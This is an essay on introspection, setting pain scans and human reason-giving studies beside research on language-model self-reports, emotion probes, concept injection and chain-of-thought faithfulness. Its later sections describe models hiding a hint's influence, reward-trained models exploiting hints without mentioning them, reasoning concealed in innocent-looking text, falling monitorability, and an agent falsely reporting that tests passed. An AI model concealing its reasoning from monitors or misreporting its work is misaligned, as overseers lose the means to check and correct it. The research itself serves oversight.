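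Pauen also offers a thought experiment in which researchers apply heat at six temperatures. People sort the resulting pain into weak, medium and strong, while the scanner gives a different reading for each temperature. Averaged over the group, the reported pain also rises with each step in temperature. Nine people in ten might call the pain weak at the lowest temperature, but only seven in ten at the next. Pauen takes this as very strong reason to think that the scanner distinguishes six degrees of felt pain.

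I̶t̶ ̶This conclusion is too quick, because people differ in sensitivity.

Suppose each person felt only three degrees of pain, but the temperature at which weak pain became medium varied between people. The group average would still climb with each step up in temperature, and the scanner's six readings could reflect the heat signals reaching the brain rather than how much pain people felt. Researchers would need evidence from within individuals, such as whether the same person reliably says that the hotter of two neighbouring temperatures hurts more. This is still a report, but people can often compare two sensations more finely than they can rate one.

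Pauen's most convincing example comes from experiments on *binocular rivalry*, in which one eye is shown a green grating drifting right and the other a red grating drifting left. People see one grating for a while, then the other, rather than a mixture, and they usually report each switch. Their eyes also tend to follow whichever grating they are seeing, so Frässle and colleagues (2014) used these eye movements to detect the switches.

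To find out which measure was better, they added a condition in which both eyes saw the same grating and the experimenters switched it, so they knew when each switch happened. The eye movements tracked the switches more accurately than the reports did. This is a standard in Pauen's sense, though an indirect one. Using it means assuming that the experience changes when the grating does, and Pauen accepts that someone could challenge this. It also means assuming that what holds for switches made by an experimenter holds for spontaneous ones.

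When the researchers relied on eye movements alone, which they could measure without asking for reports, they no longer found the activity in central brain areas that had appeared when people were reporting. That activity may therefore reflect reporting rather than seeing, although researchers still dispute the interpretation.

The evidence that a pain scan has already outperformed reports is weaker. Ma and colleagues (2016) gave people citalopram, an antidepressant that can also relieve pain, and applied painful heat. Both the reports and the pain signature suggested that the drug helped, but only the signature showed a statistically significant effect. Pauen takes this as a sign that the signature might be slightly more sensitive. But one result can just reach significance while another falls just short, even when the two don't differ significantly. And if the drug reduced the brain response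 more than it reduced the pain, the signature would have exaggerated the benefit.

Heat is an imperfect standard, since the same temperature can hurt more or less depending on expectation, stress and how warm the skin was beforehand. Researchers can control for these influences once they know about them, as they did with the candle, though Pauen admits that there are many more of them than in most of physics. He presents his examples as proofs of principle, and they do show that an instrument calibrated on reports can become more accurate than those reports.

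### Why a scan still doesn't overrule a patient

Self-rating scales nevertheless remain the "golden standards" in the clinic (Xu and Huang, 2020, *Objective Pain Assessment*). One reason seems to be how pain is defined. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience, so it seems that only the person having the experience can say whether it is there. Nahmias (2002), in *Verbal Reports on the Contents of Consciousness*, recalls a birthing coach who taught expectant parents that "Pain is whatever she says it is."

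The definition identifies pain with an experience, not with a report of it. Mouraux and Iannetti (2018), in *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, note that patients may exaggerate their pain, even unconsciously, so that a caregiver takes it seriously, while others play it down to avoid being a nuisance. Patients can exaggerate or play down their pain only if there is a fact about it that they can misreport.

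Mouraux and Iannetti also write that the only way to test another measure of pain is to compare it with verbal reports. This seems to raise the ceiling problem again, but they partly answer it by suggesting that reports from large samples under controlled conditions may be more reliable than one patient's report in a clinic. A measure built on those large samples could therefore, in principle, correct the patient's report.

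The definition does rule out substituting *nociception*, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, for pain. Davis (2016) points out in *Legal and ethical issues of using brain imaging to diagnose pain* that researchers can still record nociceptive activity in the brains of people under anaesthesia, who feel no pain. A test for pain based on nociception would wrongly classify these people as being in pain, even if it measured nociception perfectly.

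The technical objections are stronger. Loud noises, touches and other attention-grabbing stimuli can produce much the same large-scale brain responses as painful ones. Researchers have even found a virtually identical response in people born unable to feel pain. Mouraux and Iannetti therefore want researchers to compare pain with sensations that are equally unpleasant, noticeable and important but don't hurt. Without such comparisons, a supposed pain signature might reflect unpleasantness instead.

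Most of the evidence also concerns brief pain in small groups of healthy young adults, but patients whose reports are disputed usually have chronic pain. Chronic pain typically continues without any stimulus that a researcher could switch on and off, so it has no equivalent of the heat standard. Functional MRI is also limited because blood flow can only increase so far. If chronic pain already keeps a region active, extra activity may not show up. Davis concluded in 2016 that no brain-imaging marker for chronic pain existed, and Xu and Huang still considered the specificity of such scans questionable in 2020.

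Even an accurate test can be poor grounds for disbelieving someone. If 1,000 people claim compensation for pain and 900 of them are in pain, a scan with 95% sensitivity and specificity would miss 45 of the 900 and correctly show no pain in 95 of the other 100. So 45 of the 140 people with a negative scan, about one in three, would be in pain.

A judge has already admitted a pain scan as evidence, though in support of a patient. Carl Koch had burned his arm at work and sued his employer over lasting pain. A neuroscientist scanned him while stimulating each arm and said that his brain responded differently to the injured one. After the judge's ruling, Koch settled for much more than the employer had first offered. He may well have been in pain, but the scan was bad evidence for it. Davis objects that the test measured his response to stimulation and not his continuing pain, had no safeguards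 against deception, and didn't show that his response was abnormal compared with healthy people's.

There are moral reasons for caution as well. If a scan wrongly shows pain, an insurer may pay a claim it shouldn't, or a doctor may give unnecessary treatment. Davis is more worried about scans that wrongly show no pain, because a patient could be denied treatment and her relationships with her family, employer and doctors could suffer. Requiring a scan also implies that patients have to prove they are honest. Many couldn't have one anyway, for instance because they have a pacemaker or live far from a large city.

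These are good reasons to act on a report one doubts, but not to believe it. Nahmias describes American standards that required hospitals to record pain ratings as a "fifth vital sign" alongside pulse, temperature, breathing and blood pressure. Their main purpose was to secure pain relief rather than to help with diagnosis, because four in ten patients with moderate to severe pain weren't getting enough relief.

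For now, the technical problems are enough to explain why a normal scan shouldn't override a complaint of pain. If those problems were solved, the moral reasons would still justify requiring stronger evidence to withhold treatment than to give it, but they wouldn't justify ignoring the scan.

A scan would be most useful for people who can't report at all, such as infants or patients with disorders of consciousness, but its calibration is also least certain for them. Mouraux and Iannetti warn that these patients' brains can differ from those of the healthy adults on whom researchers develop pain markers. They criticise the inference, in a 2015 press release, that newborns feel pain as adults do because their brains "light up" in a similar way. That conclusion would follow only if the activity were specific to pain.

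### Asking a language model how it feels

Calibration is much harder with a language model than with an infant. An infant's brain is at least a human brain, and heat that hurts adults probably hurts babies too. Nobody knows what, if anything, reliably gives a language model a feeling. Experimenters can impose a known state by adding a pattern to the model's activations, as in concept injection. This gives them a standard for testing whether the model detects the pattern, but not whether having it feels like anything.

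In 2023 Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed making models' reports more informative by training a model on questions about itself whose answers developers can check, while avoiding training that pushes it towards particular answers about consciousness or feelings. If the model learned to answer by drawing on its own states, the skill might carry over to questions that nobody can check. Thermometer makers also trusted their instruments beyond the points they had checked, but mostly between two fixed points. Questions about feelings don't lie between checkable questions in any obvious sense, so trusting the answers is more like trusting a thermometer far above its highest fixed point, where it may have failed.

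Another proposal is to weigh a report by what caused it. People usually say they are in pain because they are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. We could learn nothing from their denials, because they would deny being in pain either way. A model's claims about its feelings might be equally uninformative if they come from imitation, role-play or what its developers rewarded. Researchers could try to trace which internal processes produced a claim, and discount it if those processes would have produced the same words whether or not the model felt anything.

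This should work better for dismissing reports than for confirming them. If the tracing shows that a claim of distress depends on a persistent internal state and not on a memorised phrase, one would still have to know whether that state is distress. Supporters of the proposal can fairly reply that they can trust some causes more than others without a full theory of consciousness. But without a single case where the answer is known, it is hard to say how much more credible a report becomes once the obvious bad causes have been ruled out.

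Researchers can control the wording of a question, but neutral wording is hard to find. One questionnaire condition in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) asks a model to answer items about human psychology using its own "functional analog" of whatever each item describes. The instructions tell it to reflect on its "actual processing", not on what an AI "should" say, and to reply with a single number. This wording discourages refusals and makes the answers easy to compare, but it also presupposes that the model has such an analog. A model without one would still have to pick a number, and telling it to reflect on its processing wouldn't give it the ability to do so.

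Examples in the prompt can also affect a model's self-reports. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad intervened on the activations of three open models and asked for reports about affect-like states. When the prompt contained examples from the wrong source, the reports shifted towards the kind of answer those examples gave. Tying the report explicitly to the actual intervention reduced the shift. Konrad recommends keeping the intervention fixed and varying the examples before treating accurate reports as evidence that a model has its own mechanism for producing them.

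### Ratings and emotion probes

*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compares models' ratings of their own states with probe readings. Most of the experiments used a small model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. A second model played the user in 40 ten-turn conversations on everyday topics such as meal planning. After each turn, the researchers asked Llama to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so Llama never saw its earlier ratings.

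To make the happiness probe, the researchers had the model answer neutral questions, for example about photosynthesis, under instructions that induced either happiness or sadness. They subtracted the average "sad" activation from the average "happy" one to get a direction, and the probe score measured how far the model's activations lay along it. They made the other probes the same way. All the scores came from the model's last reply before the rating question, so the question couldn't influence them.

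The model's written ratings were not much use because it often gave the same number turn after turn, so the researchers looked at the probabilities it assigned to all ten digits. If a model gives 6 a probability of 10%, 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 30%, it will normally write 7, but its average rating is (0.1 × 6) + (0.6 × 7) + (0.3 × 8) = 7.2. These averages changed over the conversation even when the written number didn't.

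The averaged ratings also tracked the probe scores, with rank correlations ranging from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put all the cases in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. With random directions in place of the probes, the correlations were between −0.11 and 0.17. Adding the happy direction to the activations raised the happiness ratings, and subtracting it lowered them, though the conversation stayed the same.

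So the ratings carry information about something inside the model that also affects them. This meets Martorell and Bianchi's definition of introspection, which they explicitly separate from claims about conscious experience. But a direction that makes a model write more cheerfully would presumably also make it give more cheerful ratings, even if no process in the model monitors its mood. The successful measure is also partly an instrument reading, since it comes from probabilities that someone talking to the model wouldn't normally see.

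In a larger Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, the correlations reached 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest, but only 0.07 for impulsivity and −0.23 for focus. The model may be unable to report these last two states, or the probes may be bad, since the researchers had tuned their method on the smaller model. They checked whether adding each probe's direction moved the ratings the right way. It moved them the wrong way for focus in a 1-billion-parameter model and for impulsivity in the 8-billion one, so the researchers left those two cases out of their average across concepts. This is a sensible test of a probe, but it uses the reports to decide which probes to trust, even though the probes are meant to test those reports.

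In the 3-billion-parameter model, the averaged wellbeing ratings rose over the conversation while the probe score stayed roughly flat. Martorell and Bianchi suggest that the ratings may capture something the probe misses, but the ratings may also have risen for some reason unrelated to wellbeing. Frässle's team could settle a similar question about eye movements by switching the picture themselves, but nobody knows how to raise a model's wellbeing by a known amount.

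Developers have begun to publish such comparisons too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, considers self-reports alongside behaviour and emotion probes. In automated interviews on 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory, the model rated its feelings as mildly negative in 43.2% of answers and mildly positive in 33.8%. In 83% of the interviews, it also raised the concern that its self-reports were unreliable because they came from its training.

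Anthropic has the same concern, though it trusts this model's reports slightly more than those of earlier models. The answers are less formulaic and less influenced by leading questions. In Jack and Roepstorff's terms, this is evidence of reliability and consistency, but not of validity. A model trained to have a settled character would give settled answers whether or not they were true. Self-rated feelings became much more positive with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, when Anthropic made major changes to its character training, although the company doesn't claim to have shown that the changes caused the shift.

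Anthropic built its emotion probes from stories in which characters feel particular emotions. It then asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances and used another model to rate the emotion expressed in the answers. The correlations between probe readings and ratings ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for how positive or negative the emotion was. Even at 0.46, one measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

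In one answer, the model described "something that functions like resistance" and added that it was not exactly distress. The judge scored the emotion in the answer at only 1.2 out of 10, but the probes for depression-related concepts read two standard deviations above their average. Anthropic found that such mismatches were concentrated in answers that described an emotion without expressing it. The probes respond to emotion concepts connected with any character in the text, including the user, so a high reading may reflect what the answer is about rather than distress the model is hiding.

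The log of the coding agent that reported "All tests pass" recorded its commands, so it would have looked different if the agent had run the tests. People could identify a test command without relying on the agent's report. But we don't know whether the depression probes would have given a different reading if the model had felt nothing, or if it had felt a great deal. The model's report could be false, the probe could be responding to the subject matter, or the model could be representing distress without being distressed. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat probe readings as evidence for or against subjective experience.

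The probes can be stronger evidence against a narrower claim. Anthropic has found that adding emotion patterns to a model's activations can change its preferences and behaviour. If a model said that no representation of desperation was influencing its work, researchers could look for one, suppress it and see whether the work changed. A change could show that the model was wrong about what was influencing it, even if nobody could say whether it felt desperate.

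## Reports of reasons in people and in language models

Psychologists were varying the influences on people's decisions and asking people for their reasons long before anyone tested a language model by removing a suspected influence and running it again. The reasons people gave were often wrong.

### Stockings and detergent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

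In another experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight pairs used as cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it or they liked the box.

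Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause behaviour of that kind, not by consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. If so, outsiders who share the same ideas about what is plausible should give the same explanations. To check this, the researchers described the word-pair experiment to people who hadn't taken part and asked which cues would affect which answers. These observers' guesses correlated with the students' reports, but both correlated slightly negatively with the actual effects.

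Nisbett and Bellows made the comparison in more detail. Women read a long job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had never seen the application estimated the same influences from short descriptions.

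On the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, and the observers' estimates correlated 0.98. On how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the readers' correlations were only between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers did about as badly. But the two groups agreed closely on all four qualities.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report shouldn't count as awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Li uses much the same standard to define privileged access in AI models, comparing a model with a second model used to explain it.

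### What the experiments leave open

The word-pair experiment can't show which students were wrong about their reasons. Students gave the expected answer 20% of the time if they had learned the cue and 10% of the time if they hadn't. On these averages, about half of the students who learned a cue and gave the expected answer would have given it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may have been the right explanation for them. It may even have been part of the explanation for the others, if the cue only worked on people who already knew the brand well. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their subjects may often have been right to say that something else mattered more.

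Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, raise a different objection to the stocking study, which is that position itself may not have caused the choices. Shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right, in which case their choices depended on which pair they saw last. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that people may have habitually held off on early items in case something better came along. A shopper following that habit would have been right to deny that she cared where the stockings lay on the table. The interviewers would have needed to ask about the order in which she looked at them.

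In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and, in some rounds, asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

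People noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have noticed. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got a similar result with jam and tea. Participants tasted or smelled the sample they had rejected while explaining why they had preferred it, and detected no more than a third of the switches. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

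Some of the explanations had to be false, since a man who picked a blonde woman can't have picked her for her dark hair. Others fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had liked her smile. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of switched choices and explanations of real ones. So, at least for choices like these, a confident and detailed explanation is no more likely to be true than a vague one.

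The results don't show that people also make up their reasons for the choices they really made, a more radical possibility that Johansson and colleagues mention, because true and false explanations can sound alike. The participants couldn't explain their choices before the photographs were switched, so we can't tell whether they knew their reasons then. They may have remembered the face they chose poorly, or trusted the photograph in their hand more than their memory.

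The comparison with observers is also open to criticism. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that it confounds the test, and that subjects' reports may reflect what they thought the experimenters expected. The intelligence ratings show why agreement with observers is hard to interpret. The readers could have known from introspection that the applicant's academic results had influenced them, while the observers only guessed. Agreement on the wrong answer is better evidence that both groups were guessing, since introspection is unlikely to produce the same mistakes as an outsider's theory.

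Nisbett and Bellows also compared averages for whole groups. Each woman read only one version of the application, so nobody knew how much the coffee had swayed any individual reader. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) got around this by having each participant make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. The homes differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person had given each feature, then compared the estimates with the weights the person reported.

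The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a repeat with different choices. In a third study, about films, it was 0.57. When the researchers described the rental task to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of only 0.44, and the senior faculty among them predicted an even lower one.

Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid them for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was still 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The participants therefore met Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness, even though these observers had far more information than those in the 1977 study.

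The conditions were favourable, though, because the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the task spelled out the features for them. They didn't have to detect an influence like the order of the stockings, which hardly anyone would think of as a reason. People can apparently know how they weighed the factors they considered and still miss other influences on their choice.

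Nisbett and Wilson could accept much of this. They allow that people know what they were attending to and what they intended, but they call this knowledge of mental *content* rather than mental *process*. By that definition, a tenant who knows she was mainly looking at the kitchens doesn't know the process by which she chose. But someone who asks for her reasons usually just wants to know what she was looking at.

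### The planted-hint test

Language models have a weakness much like the shoppers'. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models questions containing cues such as an answer attributed to an expert or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the cues systematically affected the models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought.

Chen and colleagues developed this into a broader test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. They applied it to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young's version works as follows:

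1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question, but B when the prompt includes a professor's opinion. If its chain of thought gives only chemical reasons for B, it omits the opinion, which presumably caused the switch.

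Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young tested 12 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, on 498 questions. Five of his hints added text to the prompt: the professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given the same answer before, an answer key in the question's metadata, a note about what the automatic grader expected, and a statement that someone had obtained the answer without authorisation. These hints produced 10,276 switches.

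Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate across the cases was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. The models acknowledged the grader's expectations and the unauthorised answer in nearly four in five cases, but their own supposed earlier answer in only about one in three.

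These figures depend heavily on the grader. Young also ran the cases through a keyword search and passed those without a match to a panel of three models. This method found acknowledgment in 82.6% of the same cases, and it disagreed with Claude Sonnet 4 much more on some models and hints than on others:

| Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |
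| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first among the 12 models under one method and seventh under the other, probably mainly because the methods test for different things. The keyword search accepts any mention of the hint, whereas Young told Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model might write that the professor favours B and that it will work the problem out for itself, then produce a weak argument for B. That chain of thought mentions the hint but misrepresents its role.

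The wording of the hints seems to matter too. Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his grader used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the grader as well as the model, so neither 39% nor 75% is a fixed trait of DeepSeek-R1.

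The hints may not have caused all of the switches. Young ran each question once with each hint, and small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer for no obvious reason. His sixth hint gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It only reordered the options to put the target answer first, and it produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If the hint about an earlier answer produced as many accidental switches, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases, and excluding them would raise its faithfulness rate from 35.5% to about 50%. The correction would be small for the hints that produced thousands of switches.

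All Young's hints also pointed to wrong answers. Cornish and Rogers, whose work he reviews, gave DeepSeek-R1 both harmful and helpful hints on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A model that acknowledges most misleading hints may therefore still fail to acknowledge the hints that helped it. Perhaps a model is more likely to mention a hint that conflicts with its own working.

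Users who see only a model's final answer may learn even less about the hint's influence than the graders did. In a rougher comparison based on keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. This gap is not enough to support Young's suggestion that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers, because the prompt asked the model only to select an answer, and it is normal to do that without giving reasons.

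### How a model adds 36 and 59

The planted-hint test shows that an explanation is incomplete. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes an explanation that appears to be wrong. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced which patterns in its activations contributed to the answer.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum's approximate size, and the other worked out its last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

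This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. The model's training text contains many explanations of how to add, and carrying the 1 is a plausible account of how anyone would get 95. A second model that had never seen the sum could have given the same explanation, so the explanation is not evidence that the first model had access to its own calculation.

The explanation is a good argument that 95 is the right answer, but a false account of how the model arrived at it. People often confuse the two, and "How did you get that?" can be a request for either. A teacher checking a pupil's homework may only need the argument. An engineer who wants to know whether the model will also add much larger numbers correctly needs to know the method it uses.

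The case against the model's account depends on how accurate the tracing is, and tracing gives a simplified picture of the computation. But the researchers could also test that picture by changing the patterns they had found and checking whether the answer changed as expected.

### When the model needs to write it down

Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. If it had written out the carrying first, those digits could have helped produce the answer. The written reasoning might then have been a fairly accurate record of how the model reached the answer.

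METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defended chains of thought in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can follow a hint such as "the professor says B" without any reasoning, so its chain of thought can easily leave the hint out. METR tested hints that took several steps to work out. When models needed to reason in writing to use a hint, their chains of thought nearly always showed that they were using it. METR argued that developers may be able to catch many of the most dangerous things a model could do by reading its reasoning, because those things would require complicated planning.

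Researchers can directly test how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Lanham and colleagues truncated and paraphrased Claude models' chains of thought and inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answers changed. If a model gives the same answer after its argument is corrupted, the argument can't have mattered much. According to Young, the influence of the written reasoning on the answer varied substantially from task to task. One would expect this variation if models rely on written reasoning mainly for problems they can't solve without it.

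A chain of thought can be unfaithful in some respects and still be useful for monitoring. Researchers call a model *monitorable* to the extent that someone reading its reasoning can detect the behaviour they care about, which doesn't require the reasoning to mention every cause. A model's reasoning may misstate the motive for deleting a log file, but if it includes the commands the model is going to run, a reader can stop the deletion. Meek and colleagues found that models can also appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because their reasoning leaves out key factors.

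METR's argument is weaker for behaviour that takes little planning. A model can flatter a user, favour one job applicant or copy a leaked answer without writing down any intermediate steps. Training can also change a model's behaviour without its explanations reflecting the change. Chen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, in a setting where hints led to reward. The models learned to exploit the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Roger and Greenblatt have also shown that models can hide reasoning steps in text that looks innocent to a human reader, so even complicated reasoning may not be readable.

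Monitorability may also get worse as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for its model GPT-6 Astra. A monitor that worked on one model may therefore not work on its successor, so developers need to test it again, for instance by planting known misbehaviour and counting how often the monitor finds it.

### What an intervention can refute

Interventions work best for refuting a claim that something made no difference. To test a model's claim that the professor's opinion didn't affect its answer, researchers can run the question many times with the opinion and many times without. If the model answers B in 90% of the runs with the opinion and 10% of the runs without it, the claim is false for most of the B answers given with the opinion, though about one in nine would probably have been B without it.

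This is much harder to do with people. A shopper who has already examined the stockings can't examine them for the first time again. Psychologists therefore usually compare groups, which shows that position affected some shoppers but not which ones. Johansson and colleagues could identify individuals whose explanations were wrong only because they knew which photograph each person had picked.

A claim that something *did* make the difference is harder to refute. Li's medical model might give the patient's heartburn as its reason for diagnosing acid reflux, then give the same diagnosis after someone deletes the heartburn from the notes. This would show that the heartburn wasn't necessary. But the other symptoms may have been enough on their own, and the heartburn may still have contributed when it was in the notes. To show that it played no part, researchers would need evidence of how the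 model reached the original diagnosis, like Anthropic's evidence about the two paths a model uses to add numbers.

An omission is different from either kind of claim. Someone who says she chose the stockings for their fine knit hasn't said that nothing else influenced her. If an experiment shows that their position influenced her, her explanation is incomplete, but the knit may have mattered too. The experiment gives us reason to doubt that she listed every cause, but it doesn't justify overriding what she said. If she then denies that position had any effect, the experiment could refute that denial, provided it tested position in the sense she meant.

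The planted-hint test counts omissions, because nobody asks the models whether the hint affected them. When a model switches to B and argues for B from chemistry, the argument may be a pretext that had no effect on the answer. Or the hint may have led the model to look for arguments for B, and the model settled on B because it found one. In that case the chemistry was a real cause, and the chain of thought left out what prompted the search. Researchers could distinguish the two by keeping the hint and altering the argument so that it no longer supports B. If the model still answers B, the argument was probably a pretext.

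Researchers could also ask the model whether the hint had influenced it. When asked, about a third of Nisbett and Wilson's students said that the word pairs had probably affected them, although they had hardly ever mentioned this unprompted. But people also report influences that didn't occur. For one of the eight target words, the number of students who reported an influence was 2.4 times the number who had probably been influenced. In another experiment, people watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said that it had lowered at least one of them. Anyone who asks a model about a hint should therefore also ask in cases where the hint had no effect, because a yes is uninformative if the model gives it every time.

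## What language models can report about their internal states

To check a model's answers about an internal state, experimenters need to ask the same question when the state is absent too, as they do with hints. They can do this by adding a pattern to the model's activations in some trials and nothing in others.

### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for counting a model's description of its own state as introspective. Each excludes something that could pass for introspection:

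1. *Accuracy*: the description is true. This excludes confabulation, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1.
2. *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. This excludes true statements learned by rote. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it may say so only because its developers trained it to.
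3. *Internality*: the state affects the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. This excludes inferences that any reader could make. A model that experimenters have steered towards one topic may notice after a few sentences that it keeps returning to it.
4. *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't merely act on it. Suppose experimenters make the word "love" more likely and ask the model what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as is natural, and then write "love" because that is now the likeliest word. The answer is accurate, but the model recognised nothing about itself before finishing the sentence.

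Comsa and Shanahan's definition requires only a causal connection between state and report, so it would apparently count the "love" answer as introspection. The same doubt about whether this is really introspection applies to the happiness ratings that Martorell and Bianchi raised by adding a "happy" direction.

Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that any model meets the fourth condition. The experiments test it indirectly, with questions that a model couldn't answer from an impulse to say a particular word alone. An impulse to say "love" can lead a model to complete "I am thinking about" with that word, but it doesn't explain why the model would answer yes when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought.

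### Concept injection

Lindsey's main experiment works like this:

1. Choose a word, such as "dust". Ask the model to talk about dust, and record its activation at one layer just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average activation. The remaining pattern represents dust in particular.
3. In a new conversation, explain to the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations.
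4. Multiply the dust pattern by a chosen strength and add it at the same layer while the model reads the question and replies. On control trials, add nothing.
5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Another model graded the replies. A reply passed only if it was coherent, said that the model detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. Without this last requirement, a model could pass by inferring the injection from an odd word it had already written, such as "dust". One reply failed because it denied any injected thought, referred to "my typical amphitheaters" and only then changed its answer.

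Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best of the nine Claude models in the experiment, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials, and neither did any other released model. (Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.)

At these rates, a model's report of an injection is much more informative than a denial. In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, the model would report about 20 injections, nearly all correctly. It would deny an injection in the other 180 or so trials, and about 80 of those denials would be wrong.

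Lindsey tested whether the injections simply made the model more inclined to say yes by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lindsey also tested whether an injection made the model more likely to talk about dust, so that it claimed a detection as an excuse for mentioning it. In this variant, the model was allowed to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it needed no excuse. It succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, about the same rate as before.

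Later work has been less favourable. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Hahami and colleagues found that injections make models more likely to answer yes when they are asked whether anything changed. Singh and colleagues found that models can't reliably distinguish an intervention on their internal state from a manipulation of their input. A model might therefore notice something odd without registering that it is internal. This objection doesn't explain how Opus 4.1 named the right concept, but it casts doubt on whether the model met the fourth condition.

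Replies that correctly identified the injected concept also included many untested claims. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as like "a gentle intrusion or a whisper", and claimed emotional reactions in other replies. The experiment supports the model's detection and naming of the concept, but the rest may be confabulation, so some parts of a report can deserve belief when others do not.

### A model and its observers

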